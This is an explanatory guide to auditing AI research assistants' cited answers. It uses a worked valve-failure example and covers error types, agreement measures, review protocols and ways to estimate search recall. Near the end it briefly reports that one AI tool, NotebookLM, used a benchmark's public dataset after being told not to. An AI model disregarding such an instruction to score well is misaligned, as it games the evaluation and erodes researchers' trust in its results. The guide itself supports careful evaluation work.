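# Auditing how AI research assistants combine evidence from large document collections

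## What an AI research assistant does with a collection, and how its answer can mislead

An AI research assistant is a program that uses a large language model to search a set of documents, read some of them and write an answer with citations. Older tools do less of this work. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. Retrieval-augmented generation, which *QUEST* (2026) describes as the next development, fetches relevant documents and has a language model write a reply from them. A research assistant searches and reads many times, and what it reads in one round can change what it searches for in the next. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce this process to three actions: search, fetch a page and stop. The assistant gathers evidence by searching and fetching, then writes its report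 from that evidence.

Auditing an assistant's answer means checking it against the documents the assistant used and those it should have used. Suppose a company that runs pumping stations keeps an archive of 5,000 engineering reports, including incident reports, laboratory tests and maintenance notes. An engineer asks an assistant whether V-type valves, which are rated for 40 bar, have ever failed below that pressure, and why. The 5,000 reports are the *collection*, the full set of documents the engineer asked the assistant to draw on.

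### From the question to a cited answer

Most AI research assistants work in roughly the same stages. Munin, an open-source assistant that a research group can run on its own papers, is a convenient example because *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) gives the numbers for each stage.

For a long question, Munin first lists sub-questions. For the valves, these might be which V-type valves leaked, at what pressure, and what the investigators found. Munin then retrieves about 100 candidate documents, and a language model screens their abstracts and selects 25 to 30 documents to read in full. In the valve archive, that would be about 0.6% of the collection, so the answer depends heavily on which documents the model selects.

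The assistant takes notes on each document. In Munin, a note is a record with fixed fields: the claim, a value and its unit, a supporting quote, the reference, and the sub-question it belongs to. The program groups notes on the same sub-question and compares their values, so two reports with different failure pressures show up as a conflict. It then writes an outline, followed by the sections of the finished text. A run takes about 35 calls to the language model.

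Other systems divide these jobs among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found the same roles in the leading open-source systems: a searcher that compresses retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher that writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. Commercial products are organized similarly. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that launches several search agents in parallel, and a separate agent for citations.

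Anthropic's engineers wrote of that system that "the essence of search is compression", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Compression can introduce errors because the model that writes the final sentence may never have received the original passage, only a note on it or a summary of several notes. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can go wrong at each handover. Fischer and colleagues count three steps that lose information in their own design (quote to note, note to section, section to finished document), so they have the program draft from the original quotes.

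Methods also differ in when they add citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Most of the methods that use outside documents retrieve them before writing, but 18% write the text first and then look for sources to attach, so their citations don't record where the sentences came from.

### Why not give the model everything at once?

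A language model can only work with the text in its *context window*, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the valve reports average ten pages, at perhaps 500 tokens a page, the archive is 25 million tokens long, enough to fill 25 such windows.

A smaller archive would fit in the model's context window, so the assistant could read all of it without searching. However, Anthropic's own documentation warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. *LENS* (2026) adds that the user pays for all that text again with every question, and that the model may still fail to find the passage it needs. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds contradictory conclusions about whether long context or retrieval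 gives better answers, though retrieval is cheaper.

For an auditor, the main difference is where evidence can go missing. If the model had the whole collection in its context window, a report missing from the answer must have been lost during reading or writing. With a research assistant, it may have been lost earlier, during search or screening, in which case the writing model never received it. Either way, the model can also misread passages or make false connections between them.

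### Three errors in one answer

Suppose the assistant returns this:

> V-type valves have failed below their rated pressure. One valve from batch 7 leaked at 31 bar (Report 1182). It leaked because its seal had hardened (Report 1182). The seal hardened early because the supplier cured batch 7 at too low a temperature (Reports 1182 and 3067).

The answer contains a few *claims*, statements an auditor can check one by one. Every sentence after the first has a citation that opens a real report. The valve did leak at 31 bar, but the explanation is wrong in three ways.

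**Distortion.** A distorted claim has a real source but changes the strength, scope or meaning of what the source says. For example, the investigator who wrote Report 1182 concluded that seal hardening "may have contributed" to the leak, but the assistant wrote "caused". This could happen if the assistant's notes recorded "cause: seal hardening", because that entry omits the investigator's doubt and a model drafting from it cannot restore it. Distortion can occur even when the assistant has to quote its source. Munin's reading agent must produce the exact sentence behind each answer or report that it found nothing, yet Fischer and colleagues found that it misinterpreted a genuine quote in about 9% of the answers it gave.

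An **omission** is evidence in the collection that bears on the question but is missing from the answer. For example, Report 4410 describes a laboratory trial in which twelve V-type valves with hardened seals held 40 bar for a day without leaking. Hardening may still have played a part in the leak at 31 bar, but an engineer would want to see the report before ordering 500 new seals. Perhaps the search retrieved it, but the screening step discarded it because the title mentions "ageing" and not "failure". Fischer and colleagues point out that a user cannot tell whether a document was discarded in this way or was never in the collection, so they set their screener to keep doubtful papers and log a reason for each one it rejects.

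The assistant may also read a contrary report and leave it out. Yu and colleagues list neglected contradictions among the typical failures of research agents, which tend to rely on sources they meet early or that look prominent. *IterSynth* (2026), a study of an agent that keeps a running summary, describes a related pattern in which a wrong but authoritative-looking source entered the summary and then biased how the agent interpreted correct evidence in later rounds.

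An **invented link** is a connection between passages that the sources don't establish, either directly or through sound inference. For example, "batch 7" is a production run of valves in Report 1182, but in Report 3067 it is a delivery of seal rings that went into a different type of valve. The assistant treated the two as the same batch and so arrived at a root cause that nobody at the company had proposed.

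Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested for this kind of mix-up using sets of Wikipedia pages about different people or things with the same name, and found that language models often merged facts about them. They tested models from early 2024, so their result is better evidence that the error exists than of how common it is now. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts annotate 2,790 runs of research agents and found that confusion between candidates was still among the patterns in the harder cases.

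Much of the usefulness of these assistants comes from *combined claims*, which need two or more passages together to support them, so it would be a mistake to distrust them all. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls a famous case from before language models. In 1986 Don Swanson connected evidence about fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome (a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes), although no publication directly linked the oil to the syndrome. The inference was reasonable as a hypothesis because "blood viscosity" means the same thing in both sets of papers, whereas "Batch 7" means different things in different documents.

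### Why a working citation does not settle the matter

A reader can't detect these errors from the wording of the valve answer. "Caused" is as grammatical as "may have contributed", the sentence about the curing temperature reads like ordinary engineering, and nothing in the text shows that a trial was omitted.

Clicking on the citations gives only limited protection. A reader who opens Report 1182 finds a V-type valve, a leak at 31 bar, a hardened seal and the words "batch 7", and may well be satisfied. But a passage supports a claim only if a careful reader would accept the claim on the strength of that passage. The reader has to compare the exact wording to catch the distortion. Catching the invented link requires reading both reports and checking whether they concern the same batch, because each report is accurate by itself and the error is in how the assistant connected them. No citation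 leads to Report 4410, because citations attach only to what the assistant wrote, so the reader can find that trial only by going back to the collection.

Coarse citations make the comparison harder. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and only 12% cite single sentences. Fischer and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an assistant may produce an identifier that belongs to a real but unrelated publication, then read that publication and quote it accurately. Because the link works and the quotation is genuine, no automatic check in their system detects the error.

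A correct main conclusion is also weak evidence that the rest of the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found errors along the way in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. In the valve case, the engineer could confirm that a V-type valve failed below 40 bar and still replace the wrong part.

### Two traditions of checking

The checks for research assistants come mostly from two fields that had to deal with selective reading and faulty searches long before language models existed.

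One is the *systematic review*, a study that tries to answer one specific question by gathering the evidence that meets criteria fixed in advance. It is best known from medicine, where Cochrane, an international non-profit network, publishes reviews and guidance. *Chapter I* of Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers try to minimise bias by using explicit methods, which they document beforehand in a protocol. For the valves, a protocol would state which reports qualify and what counts as a failure, including whether a slow drip does. The reviewers would search the whole archive for qualifying reports and record their decisions, so that a colleague who disagreed with the exclusion of Report 4410 could find the reason and object to it. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, while a Munin run takes several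 minutes, so an auditor usually has time for only parts of the method.

The other field is *retrieval evaluation*, which measures how well search systems find what people need. Its basic tool is the test collection, which consists of documents, questions, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which question. With a very small collection, people can judge every document for every question. For large ones, Stanford NLP Group's *Assessing relevance* explains, researchers usually use pooling, in which people judge only the top results from several search systems. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, list objections to using test collections, including that judgments vary too much between people and that nobody can know how many relevant documents there are. The second objection applies to the valve archive, where no one has read all 5,000 reports with this question in mind.

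### Recall, precision and agreement beyond chance

The checks repeatedly use two measures from retrieval evaluation. *Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, and *precision* is the share of the documents it found that are relevant.

Suppose 40 of the 5,000 reports are relevant to the valve question. The search returns 100 candidates, of which 32 are relevant, so its recall is 32/40, or 80%, and its precision is 32%. Screening then cuts the 100 candidates to 30, of which 24 are relevant. This raises precision to 24/30, or 80%, but lowers recall to 24/40, or 60%. An engineer who looks through the 30 selected reports will get a good impression because most of them are relevant, but won't see the 16 relevant reports that the search missed or screening removed. In a real audit, the total number of relevant reports is also unknown, so someone has to estimate it.

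All of this depends on a *checker* to decide what is relevant and what supports what. The checker may be a person or a *model judge*, a language model that does the same job. Model judges are cheap enough to run on every claim in a long answer, but they make mistakes too, and the usual first test is how often they agree with people.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge badly. Suppose an engineer and a model judge each check 100 claims, with these results:

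| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Engineer fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 claims out of 100, which sounds fine. Yet the judge caught only four of the ten claims that the engineer rejected, and a judge that passed everything without reading it would have agreed 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

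$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and $P(E)$ is the agreement expected if both checkers gave their verdicts at random at their usual rates. Both would pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both would fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so $P(E)$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which is the score of the judge that passes everything, means agreement no better than chance.

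The Stanford text's rule of thumb is that kappa values above 0.8 are good, values from 0.67 to 0.8 are fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation. Agreement between people judging the relevance of documents is usually in the fair range, so it is unreasonable to expect a model judge to agree with them perfectly. Hirsch and colleagues had pairs of people sort 50 sentences from research agents' output into six categories, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations", and the pairs reached a kappa of 0.71. The paper's automated method, which uses a model judge, reached 0.62 against the final human labels. Hirsch and colleagues call both values "substantial" on a more lenient scale, but 0.62 falls just short of fair by the Stanford cutoffs. With only 50 sentences, the gap between 0.71 and 0.62 could easily be noise. The human figure is probably more sobering, because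 even people with training and written guidelines often disagreed about what was wrong with a sentence.

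## Fixing the question, the collection and the standard before reading the answer

An auditor who reads the valve answer first will probably judge it by the points it covers. The answer attributes the leak to a hardened seal and the hardening to a curing fault, so the obvious follow-up questions are who supplied the seals and which other batches had the same fault. The auditor has little reason to wonder whether the pressure gauges were accurate, or whether anyone tested valves with hardened seals and found that they didn't leak. Once the auditor has read an answer that describes something as a failure, it is also easy to accept whatever definition of "failure" makes that description true.

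The remedy is to write an *audit protocol* before reading the answer. It records what the question means, which documents the assistant had to draw on, and which errors would make the answer unacceptable. Ideally, a colleague who hasn't seen the answer writes it. If only the engineer who asked the question is available, they can write it while the assistant is still running. The support for this order comes mainly from long practice in systematic reviewing, where reviewers are also tempted to adjust the rules once they know the results.

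### What systematic reviewers do, and what an auditor can afford

Review teams register their protocol publicly so that anyone can compare the finished review with the plan. The core of the protocol is the *eligibility criteria*, the rules for which studies count. Teams then screen every record against those criteria. This can mean going through tens of thousands of search results to find a handful of studies, according to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026).

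Two trained researchers normally do each step independently, so that one can catch what the other misses. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, use this double process as the standard for testing AI tools. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, put the risk that a single screener wrongly excludes a relevant study at 13%. If 40 valve reports are relevant, a single screener would miss about five. If two screeners' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%, of the relevant reports, which is less than one report. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because both screeners can be misled by the same title.

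Reviewers also have to report what they did. PRISMA 2020, the usual reporting guideline for systematic reviews, has a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram. The diagram shows the number of records at each stage of the review and the reasons reviewers excluded reports after reading them in full. An extension, PRISMA-S, covers the search, including the databases, the exact search strings and the dates.

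A flow diagram for the valve answer would show that the assistant retrieved 100 of the 5,000 reports, set aside 70 after screening, read the other 30 and cited two. Of the 30 reports it read, 24 were relevant, so it left at least 22 relevant reports uncited. Most of them may repeat what the answer already contains, but an auditor would want to know whether they do.

An auditor can't copy the whole method. At one minute per summary, screening 5,000 reports would take one engineer 83 hours and two engineers 167. Formal ratings of how certain the evidence is, with tools such as GRADE, are also too slow for most audits. The rest carries over in a lighter form:

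| Safeguard | Full systematic review | Audit of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The team registers it before searching | One dated page, sent to a colleague before anyone opens the answer |
| Eligibility criteria | The team fixes them before screening | The same, after a trial on 20 or 30 reports |
| Two independent screeners | Both judge every record | Both judge a sample, plus every doubtful report |
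| Search report (PRISMA-S) | Databases, search strings, dates | The assistant's own queries, if the product shows them |
| Flow diagram (PRISMA 2020) | Counts at each stage, with reasons for exclusion | Counts from the assistant's log, with reasons where it records them |

There is some precedent for taking shortcuts here. In rapid reviews, which trade some rigour for speed, one person often screens the abstracts alone. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as the second reviewer to catch some of the relevant studies that person misses.

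The auditor also has to fix the collection, because archives grow. If someone files a new incident report the day after the assistant's run, its absence from the answer is not an error. Some reports may be scans without searchable text, or sit in a folder that the assistant had no permission to open. The engineer who asked about "our reports" meant those too, so the protocol should include them, even though the set-up, not the model, is at fault if the assistant misses them. A saved, dated list of file names is enough to settle later arguments about what the collection contained.

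### What counts as relevant

The loosest test of relevance is whether a document is on topic. If the question is whether V-type valves fail, a purchase order for sixty of them passes this test but doesn't help answer the question. A stricter test is whether the document is useful for the question. In *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a test collection that includes Chinese technical documents, assessors had to imagine they were writing the background section of a scientific paper and judge whether each document contained information central to it.

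The reports that matter most in an audit are those that could change the conclusion. Report 4410 is one, because twelve valves with hardened seals held their rated pressure in its laboratory trial. Other such reports may not look relevant. Suppose Report 2290 records that the pressure gauge at one pumping station read 4 bar too low throughout a spring, but doesn't mention valves. If another report describes a V-type valve leaking at that station that spring, at a recorded 38 bar, the true pressure was 42 bar and the valve did not fail below its rating. A screener who looks only for V-type valves and leaks would discard the gauge report.

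It therefore makes sense to include every report useful for the question and to mark separately those that could change the conclusion. Ordinary recall gives every relevant report the same weight. An assistant that found 39 of the 40 relevant reports and missed only the laboratory trial would have 97.5% recall but could still lead the engineer to replace the wrong part.

### How much people disagree

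Careful people who apply the same definition still sort documents differently. One common measure is *overlap*, the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects figures from earlier studies, in which overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. Even a single expert who judged the same documents at two different times was not fully consistent, with overlap between 0.60 and 0.81.

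Short questions probably make annotators disagree more. For *NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, four annotators graded 812 pairs of queries and documents on a three-point scale. They differed by one grade on 28% of the pairs, and on another 18% at least one chose the lowest grade and another the highest. The paper gives the example of the query "regimento interno" (rules of procedure), which doesn't show what the searcher wants to know.

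Retrieval researchers worried that disagreement between relevance assessors would make their evaluations worthless. Voorhees's classic test, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), examined whether the ranking of search systems depends on who judges the documents. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and repeats it. Each query had a main assessor, and two more people re-judged a sample of the same documents. Choosing one of the three sets of judgments for each query gives $3^m$ possible answer keys for $m$ queries. The researchers scored the systems against many of these keys and measured how often two systems swapped places in the ranking.

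Disagreements between assessors about relevance seldom changed how systems ranked. Voorhees found an overlap of only 0.36 between assessors' judgments, but the system rankings those judgments produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.89. Kendall's measure is 1 when two rankings are identical, and if there are no ties, 0.89 means that about 5.5% of all pairs of systems change order. Parry and colleagues used short passages, four grades of relevance and queries without descriptions, and found a lower overlap of 0.15 but a similar correlation of 0.90. But some systems did much worse under the new judgments, especially those built on or trained from closed language models. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned these systems, directly or indirectly, to the original assessors' idea of relevance. A company that uses the same few audit questions to choose and adjust its assistant runs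 a similar risk.

The stable rankings offer an auditor only limited reassurance. They come from averaging over many queries, where one assessor's strictness on one query matters little. An audit covers one question and one answer, and its purpose is usually to judge how good that answer is, not whether it beats another. Suppose two engineers each consider 40 valve reports relevant and their overlap is 0.36, which means they share about 21 reports. If the assistant read 24 of the first engineer's 40, its recall is 60% by that list but could be anywhere from 13% to 68% by the second engineer's. Such extremes are unlikely, but they show how little a single recall figure means without the rules used to judge relevance.

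A dispute over legal software shows this. In a lawsuit, an organisation may have to search its files for relevant documents and hand them over to the other side. The law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI tool for this work with an older machine-learning process, using 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Measured against an expert's judgments of a random sample, the AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the older process found 64%. But the older process handed over only documents that junior lawyers had also approved, and they rejected 34% of what the expert considered relevant, so the process could hardly have scored above 66% however well the software searched.

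Cormack and Grossman recalculated both results on equal terms. With the junior lawyers' filter, the AI tool scored 59.5% and the older process 64%. Without it, the scores were 88% and 97%, though the 97% is less impressive because the older software had selected about three quarters of all the documents. Most of the original 24-point gap came from who made the final decision on relevance. Cormack and Grossman also promote a rival method, but this finding doesn't depend on it.

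No rule will remove disagreement, but a rule agreed in advance keeps people from settling it in favour of the answer they have just read. This one is cheap enough for an audit:

1. Two people judge the same reports separately, noting the passage and the criterion behind each doubtful decision.
2. If one of them overlooked a fact, they correct that judgment. If they understood a criterion differently, they reword it, date the change and judge the affected reports again.
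3. If they still disagree, they include the report if it could change the conclusion. A third person, whom the protocol names, decides the remaining cases.
4. The auditor gives recall twice, once for the reports that both people accepted at first and once for those that either accepted.

The third step leans towards inclusion because an unnecessary report takes only a few minutes to read, whereas wrongly excluding one can hide an omission permanently. Checking the judges' work also helps. *NeuCLIRTech* made assessors start again if they found very few or very many relevant documents, or finished too quickly. An auditor working alone can re-judge 20 reports a week later and see how many decisions change. A language model could act as the second judge, provided someone has tested how well it does this.

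### A one-page protocol for the valve question

The engineer's colleague drafts the criteria, tries them on 30 reports from the archive, and finds two that the criteria don't clearly cover. One is the gauge record. The other, Report 2954, is a maintenance note about a V-type valve that dripped at 35 bar until a fitter tightened the packing around its stem.

The colleague borrows a scale for the severity of errors from medical reviewing. Gartlehner's April 2026 slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, define a major error as one that seriously compromises the data and could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it. A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but doesn't lead to wrong conclusions, and an inconsequential difference most likely affects neither interpretation nor conclusions.

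| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Has any V-type valve (rated for 40 bar) failed below 40 bar, and what caused each failure? |
| Purpose | To decide whether to replace parts, and which ones |
| Collection | The 5,000 reports on the saved file list of 1 November 2026, including scans |
| Date limits | Events from 1 January 2008, when the company installed its first V-type valve, to 31 October 2026 |
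| Meaning of "failure" | A leak or break that required a repair or a new part |
| Include | Reports of such failures; investigations of their causes; tests of V-type valves or their seals, including tests in which the valves held; records that correct a pressure or identify a part in another included report |
| Exclude | Purchase orders, sales brochures, and reports on other valve types that don't bear on a V-type failure |
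| Borderline: Report 2290 (gauge record) | Include. It moves a recorded leak from 38 to 42 bar, above the rating |
| Borderline: Report 2954 (drip at 35 bar) | Exclude. Tightening the packing stopped the drip, so it needed no repair or new part |
| Major errors: one fails the answer | A wrong yes or no; a cause stated as established when the reports leave it open or don't support it; omission of evidence that could change the decision about parts |
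| Moderate errors: three fail the answer | A wrong pressure that is still on the correct side of 40 bar; omission of a further failure with the same cause; a true claim with the wrong citation |
| Inconsequential differences | Rounding, spelling, order of events where nothing depends on it |
| Judges | Two engineers, with the head of maintenance deciding what they can't settle |

Some of these entries are debatable. Another engineer might count every drip as a failure, and the limit of three moderate errors is a judgment about how much error the company will accept. But because the rules are written down, a critic can challenge them directly. The author wrote the protocol without knowing what the answer contained, so it names no particular batch, seal or temperature. Under the protocol, "caused" in place of "may have contributed" is a major error because the investigator left the cause open.

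An auditor who later finds a rule foolish can change it, as long as the old version stays in the file with the date and reason for the change.

### The joint position statement and RAISE

Systematic reviewers have had to decide how much of their work they may give to AI. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set standards for reviews in health, social policy and the environment. In November 2025 they published a joint position in four journals at once.

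Under the statement by Flemyng and colleagues, review authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and humans must oversee it. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as which studies qualify or how strong the evidence is, but generally need not report help with spelling and grammar. The report should give the tool's name, version and dates of use, its task, the evidence that it was suitable, its limitations, and any interest the review authors have in it. They should record the decision to use AI in the protocol, for which the statement provides a template.

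Tool makers should publish three things: how the tool works and its terms of use; full evaluations, with details of the data behind them; and the tool's strengths, limitations and possible biases. An auditor can ask the maker for each of these. If the maker of a research assistant won't disclose how the product performed on collections like the valve archive, the company will have to test it on such collections itself.

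The statement rests on RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 contributors. The first version appeared in September 2024 and grew into three papers in 2025, which cover recommendations for each role, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, reports that by April 2026 the group had updated the papers twice more and submitted them to a journal. In September, Cochrane (2026) described them as a living collection and reported that work was under way to add guidance on AI tools to PRISMA 2020.

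RAISE now includes a framework for deciding whether to adopt a tool. A team examines the tool's purpose, the origin of its training and test data, its measured performance, its usability, and its terms and documentation. The team then decides to proceed, to proceed with mitigations, or not to proceed. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz list warning signs, such as outputs that nobody can audit or performance claims that rest only on the developer's own tests.

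RAISE's distinction between summary and synthesis applies directly to research assistants. Thomas and Hair devote a slide to the sentence "Summarisation is not synthesis". Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, interprets the recommendations in its guide *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* to mean that a language model may summarise simple elements within one study, but reviewers should not rely on it to summarise or interpret results across studies. A research assistant works across studies when it combines Reports 1182 and 3067, so by this standard the valve answer is at best a draft for a person to check.

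### Responsibility without a test?

These rules arguably assign responsibility without supplying a test. Authors must show that a tool is "methodologically sound", but the rules don't specify how many missed studies would make it unsound. A team could complete the disclosure template and still publish a poor review. The people behind the rules acknowledge this gap. Cochrane wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on how correct an AI-assisted review should be, and Thomas and Hair reported the same in 2026.

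Part of the reply is that no agreed figure existed for human reviewers either. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. A better reply is that Cochrane has started to set numbers. Its CESAR study, whose protocol Gartlehner and colleagues published in August 2026, compares AI tools with the usual human process during real review updates. Cochrane chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. (Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two employers, has invested in Nested Knowledge.)

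The Gartlehner study drops a tool from screening if its recall falls below 80%, or if even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. In data extraction, it stops if the share of major errors exceeds 3%. These stopping rules are real tests because a tool can fail them and everyone knows the limits beforehand.

The limits for recall are weakly supported. They draw on *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025), a survey of 92 respondents, some of whom were confused about what recall and precision meant in the questions. The screening rule is also lenient when there are few relevant documents. A tool that finds 36 of 40 has a recall of 90%, with a confidence interval that reaches about 96%, so it stays in the study. A tool that finds 360 of 400 has the same recall, but its interval reaches only about 93%, so the study would drop it.

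A tool's average record also can't show whether a particular answer is sound. An assistant could pass every CESAR threshold and still confuse two meanings of "batch 7", so the audit protocol has to supply the test for a single answer. Respondents to Flemyng's survey supported using AI as long as its errors did not affect the review's findings or conclusions, which is much the same standard as the valve protocol's.

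## Estimating what the search missed

Once the protocol exists, the auditor can estimate how much of the relevant evidence the assistant's search found, even though nobody knows how many relevant reports the archive holds. (Evidence that the assistant retrieved but left out of the answer takes a different check.)

Searchers are poor judges of their own recall. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit that involved just under 40,000 documents. The lawyers wrote 51 requests, and paralegals searched the documents with IBM's STAIRS software. The paralegals refined each search until the lawyers stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then had the lawyers judge random samples of the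 documents that the searches had not returned, without telling them where the samples came from. Average recall was 20% over the 40 requests used for the results.

The lawyers had seen only what the searches returned, and on average 79% of that was relevant. Blair and Maron considered whether the lawyers were confusing precision with recall, but their one statistical test of this was inconclusive. They blamed the low recall on the software, which required searchers to guess the exact words the documents used. Today's assistants can also match by meaning, so the 20% figure can't be used to estimate their recall. But someone who reads only a finished answer sees even less of the search than the lawyers did.

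Suppose the engineer widens the valve question to all failures of V-type valves, at any pressure, so that there are enough reports to count. The engineer asks the assistant to list every relevant report instead of writing an answer, and runs the request twice. Together, the two runs flag 150 different reports, of which 120 are relevant under the protocol. The first run finds 100 of these 120 and the second finds 80, with 60 in common. Neither run flags the other 4,850 reports in the collection.

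An auditor has four main ways to estimate the recall of the two runs together:

| Method | Main assumption | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Known documents | Reports that people already know about are as hard to find as the rest | 85% |
| Pooling | At least one search found each relevant report | 100%, by definition |
| Capture-recapture | One run's chance of finding a report doesn't depend on whether the other found it | 90% |
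| Elusion test | The sample is random, and the judges recognise a relevant report when they see one | 83% |

### Known documents

The simplest test is to list some relevant reports beforehand and check what share of them the search finds. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, call this share relative recall. They advise reviewers to collect the list from varied sources, preferably not the databases under test, and to have an expert check it. For the valves, maintenance staff might name eight reports, insurance claims might lead to seven more, and an old safety review might cite another five. If the two runs found 17 of these 20, estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 97%.

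The estimate is too high if the known reports are easier to find than the others, and they probably are. People are more likely to remember the valve that burst and flooded a pumping station than a laboratory trial like Report 4410, in which nothing leaked. Lagisz and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to check whether a list is representative. Few reviewers seem to try the test. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews and 100 Cochrane protocols from 2022, and found one in each group that mentioned checking a search against known studies.

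A published review can supply the list. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) compared their automated review system with a human review of seven studies. The system included five, missed one in its search, and could not obtain the full text of the other. The paper also gives a corrected figure of six out of seven, after allowing for "qualitative differences" of this kind. Under the valve protocol, a report the assistant couldn't open still counts as a miss, so five out of seven is the fairer figure. With only seven studies, its 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%.

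Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had a much longer list. They used 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Some of the same researchers had collected the articles by hand for an earlier review. In July and August 2026 they gave five AI tools the same prompt, which asked for as many articles with that exact phrase as possible. (The study went on to test how well tools read and synthesise the articles.)

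| Tool | Benchmark articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codex | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 |
| All five together | 57 |

None of the tools found the other 45, although a few of those may be among 19 articles that Gemini counted in its report but didn't name. Together the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. The researchers had to discard the search by a sixth tool, NotebookLM, because it used the benchmark's public dataset after they had told it not to. An auditor should therefore keep the list of known reports where the assistant can't read it.

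### Pooling several searches

Pooling treats all the relevant reports that the searches found as the full set. The two valve runs found 120 relevant reports between them, so the first run's pooled recall is 100/120, or 83%, and the second's is 67%. Retrieval researchers use pooling mainly to compare systems, and it works fairly well for that. But it overestimates recall whenever all the searches miss the same relevant report. If a third run found 15 more relevant reports, the first run's pooled recall would fall to 74%, even though its own results hadn't changed.

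The error can be large. In the Spanish plume results, Codex found 42 of the 57 articles in the pool, or 74%, but only 41% of the full list. The full list also came from a search and may be missing articles, so the true figure could be lower still.

A pool is more trustworthy if it combines different kinds of searcher. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had a lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and several language models screen the same 1,131 abstracts. The researchers confirmed 316 eligible studies from the full texts, and no person, team or model run had kept them all. But they didn't read the full texts of 209 records and couldn't obtain those of another 63, so they describe their recall figures as "operational" and not as shares of everything eligible.

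### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture tries to estimate what lies outside the pool by looking at how much two searches overlap. It comes from counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the basic formula to Petersen's work on migrating fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 80 fish includes 60 marked ones. The first catch therefore took about 60/80, or 75%, of the fish in the lake, which must hold about 133. In general, if the catches are $n_1$ and $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, then

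$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

The valve runs have the same numbers, so the estimate is 100 × 80/60, or 133 relevant reports, and the 120 found are 90% of them. The miss rates give the same result. The first run missed 25% of what the second found, and the second missed 40% of what the first found. If their misses are unrelated, the reports that both runs missed make up 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%, of the relevant reports.

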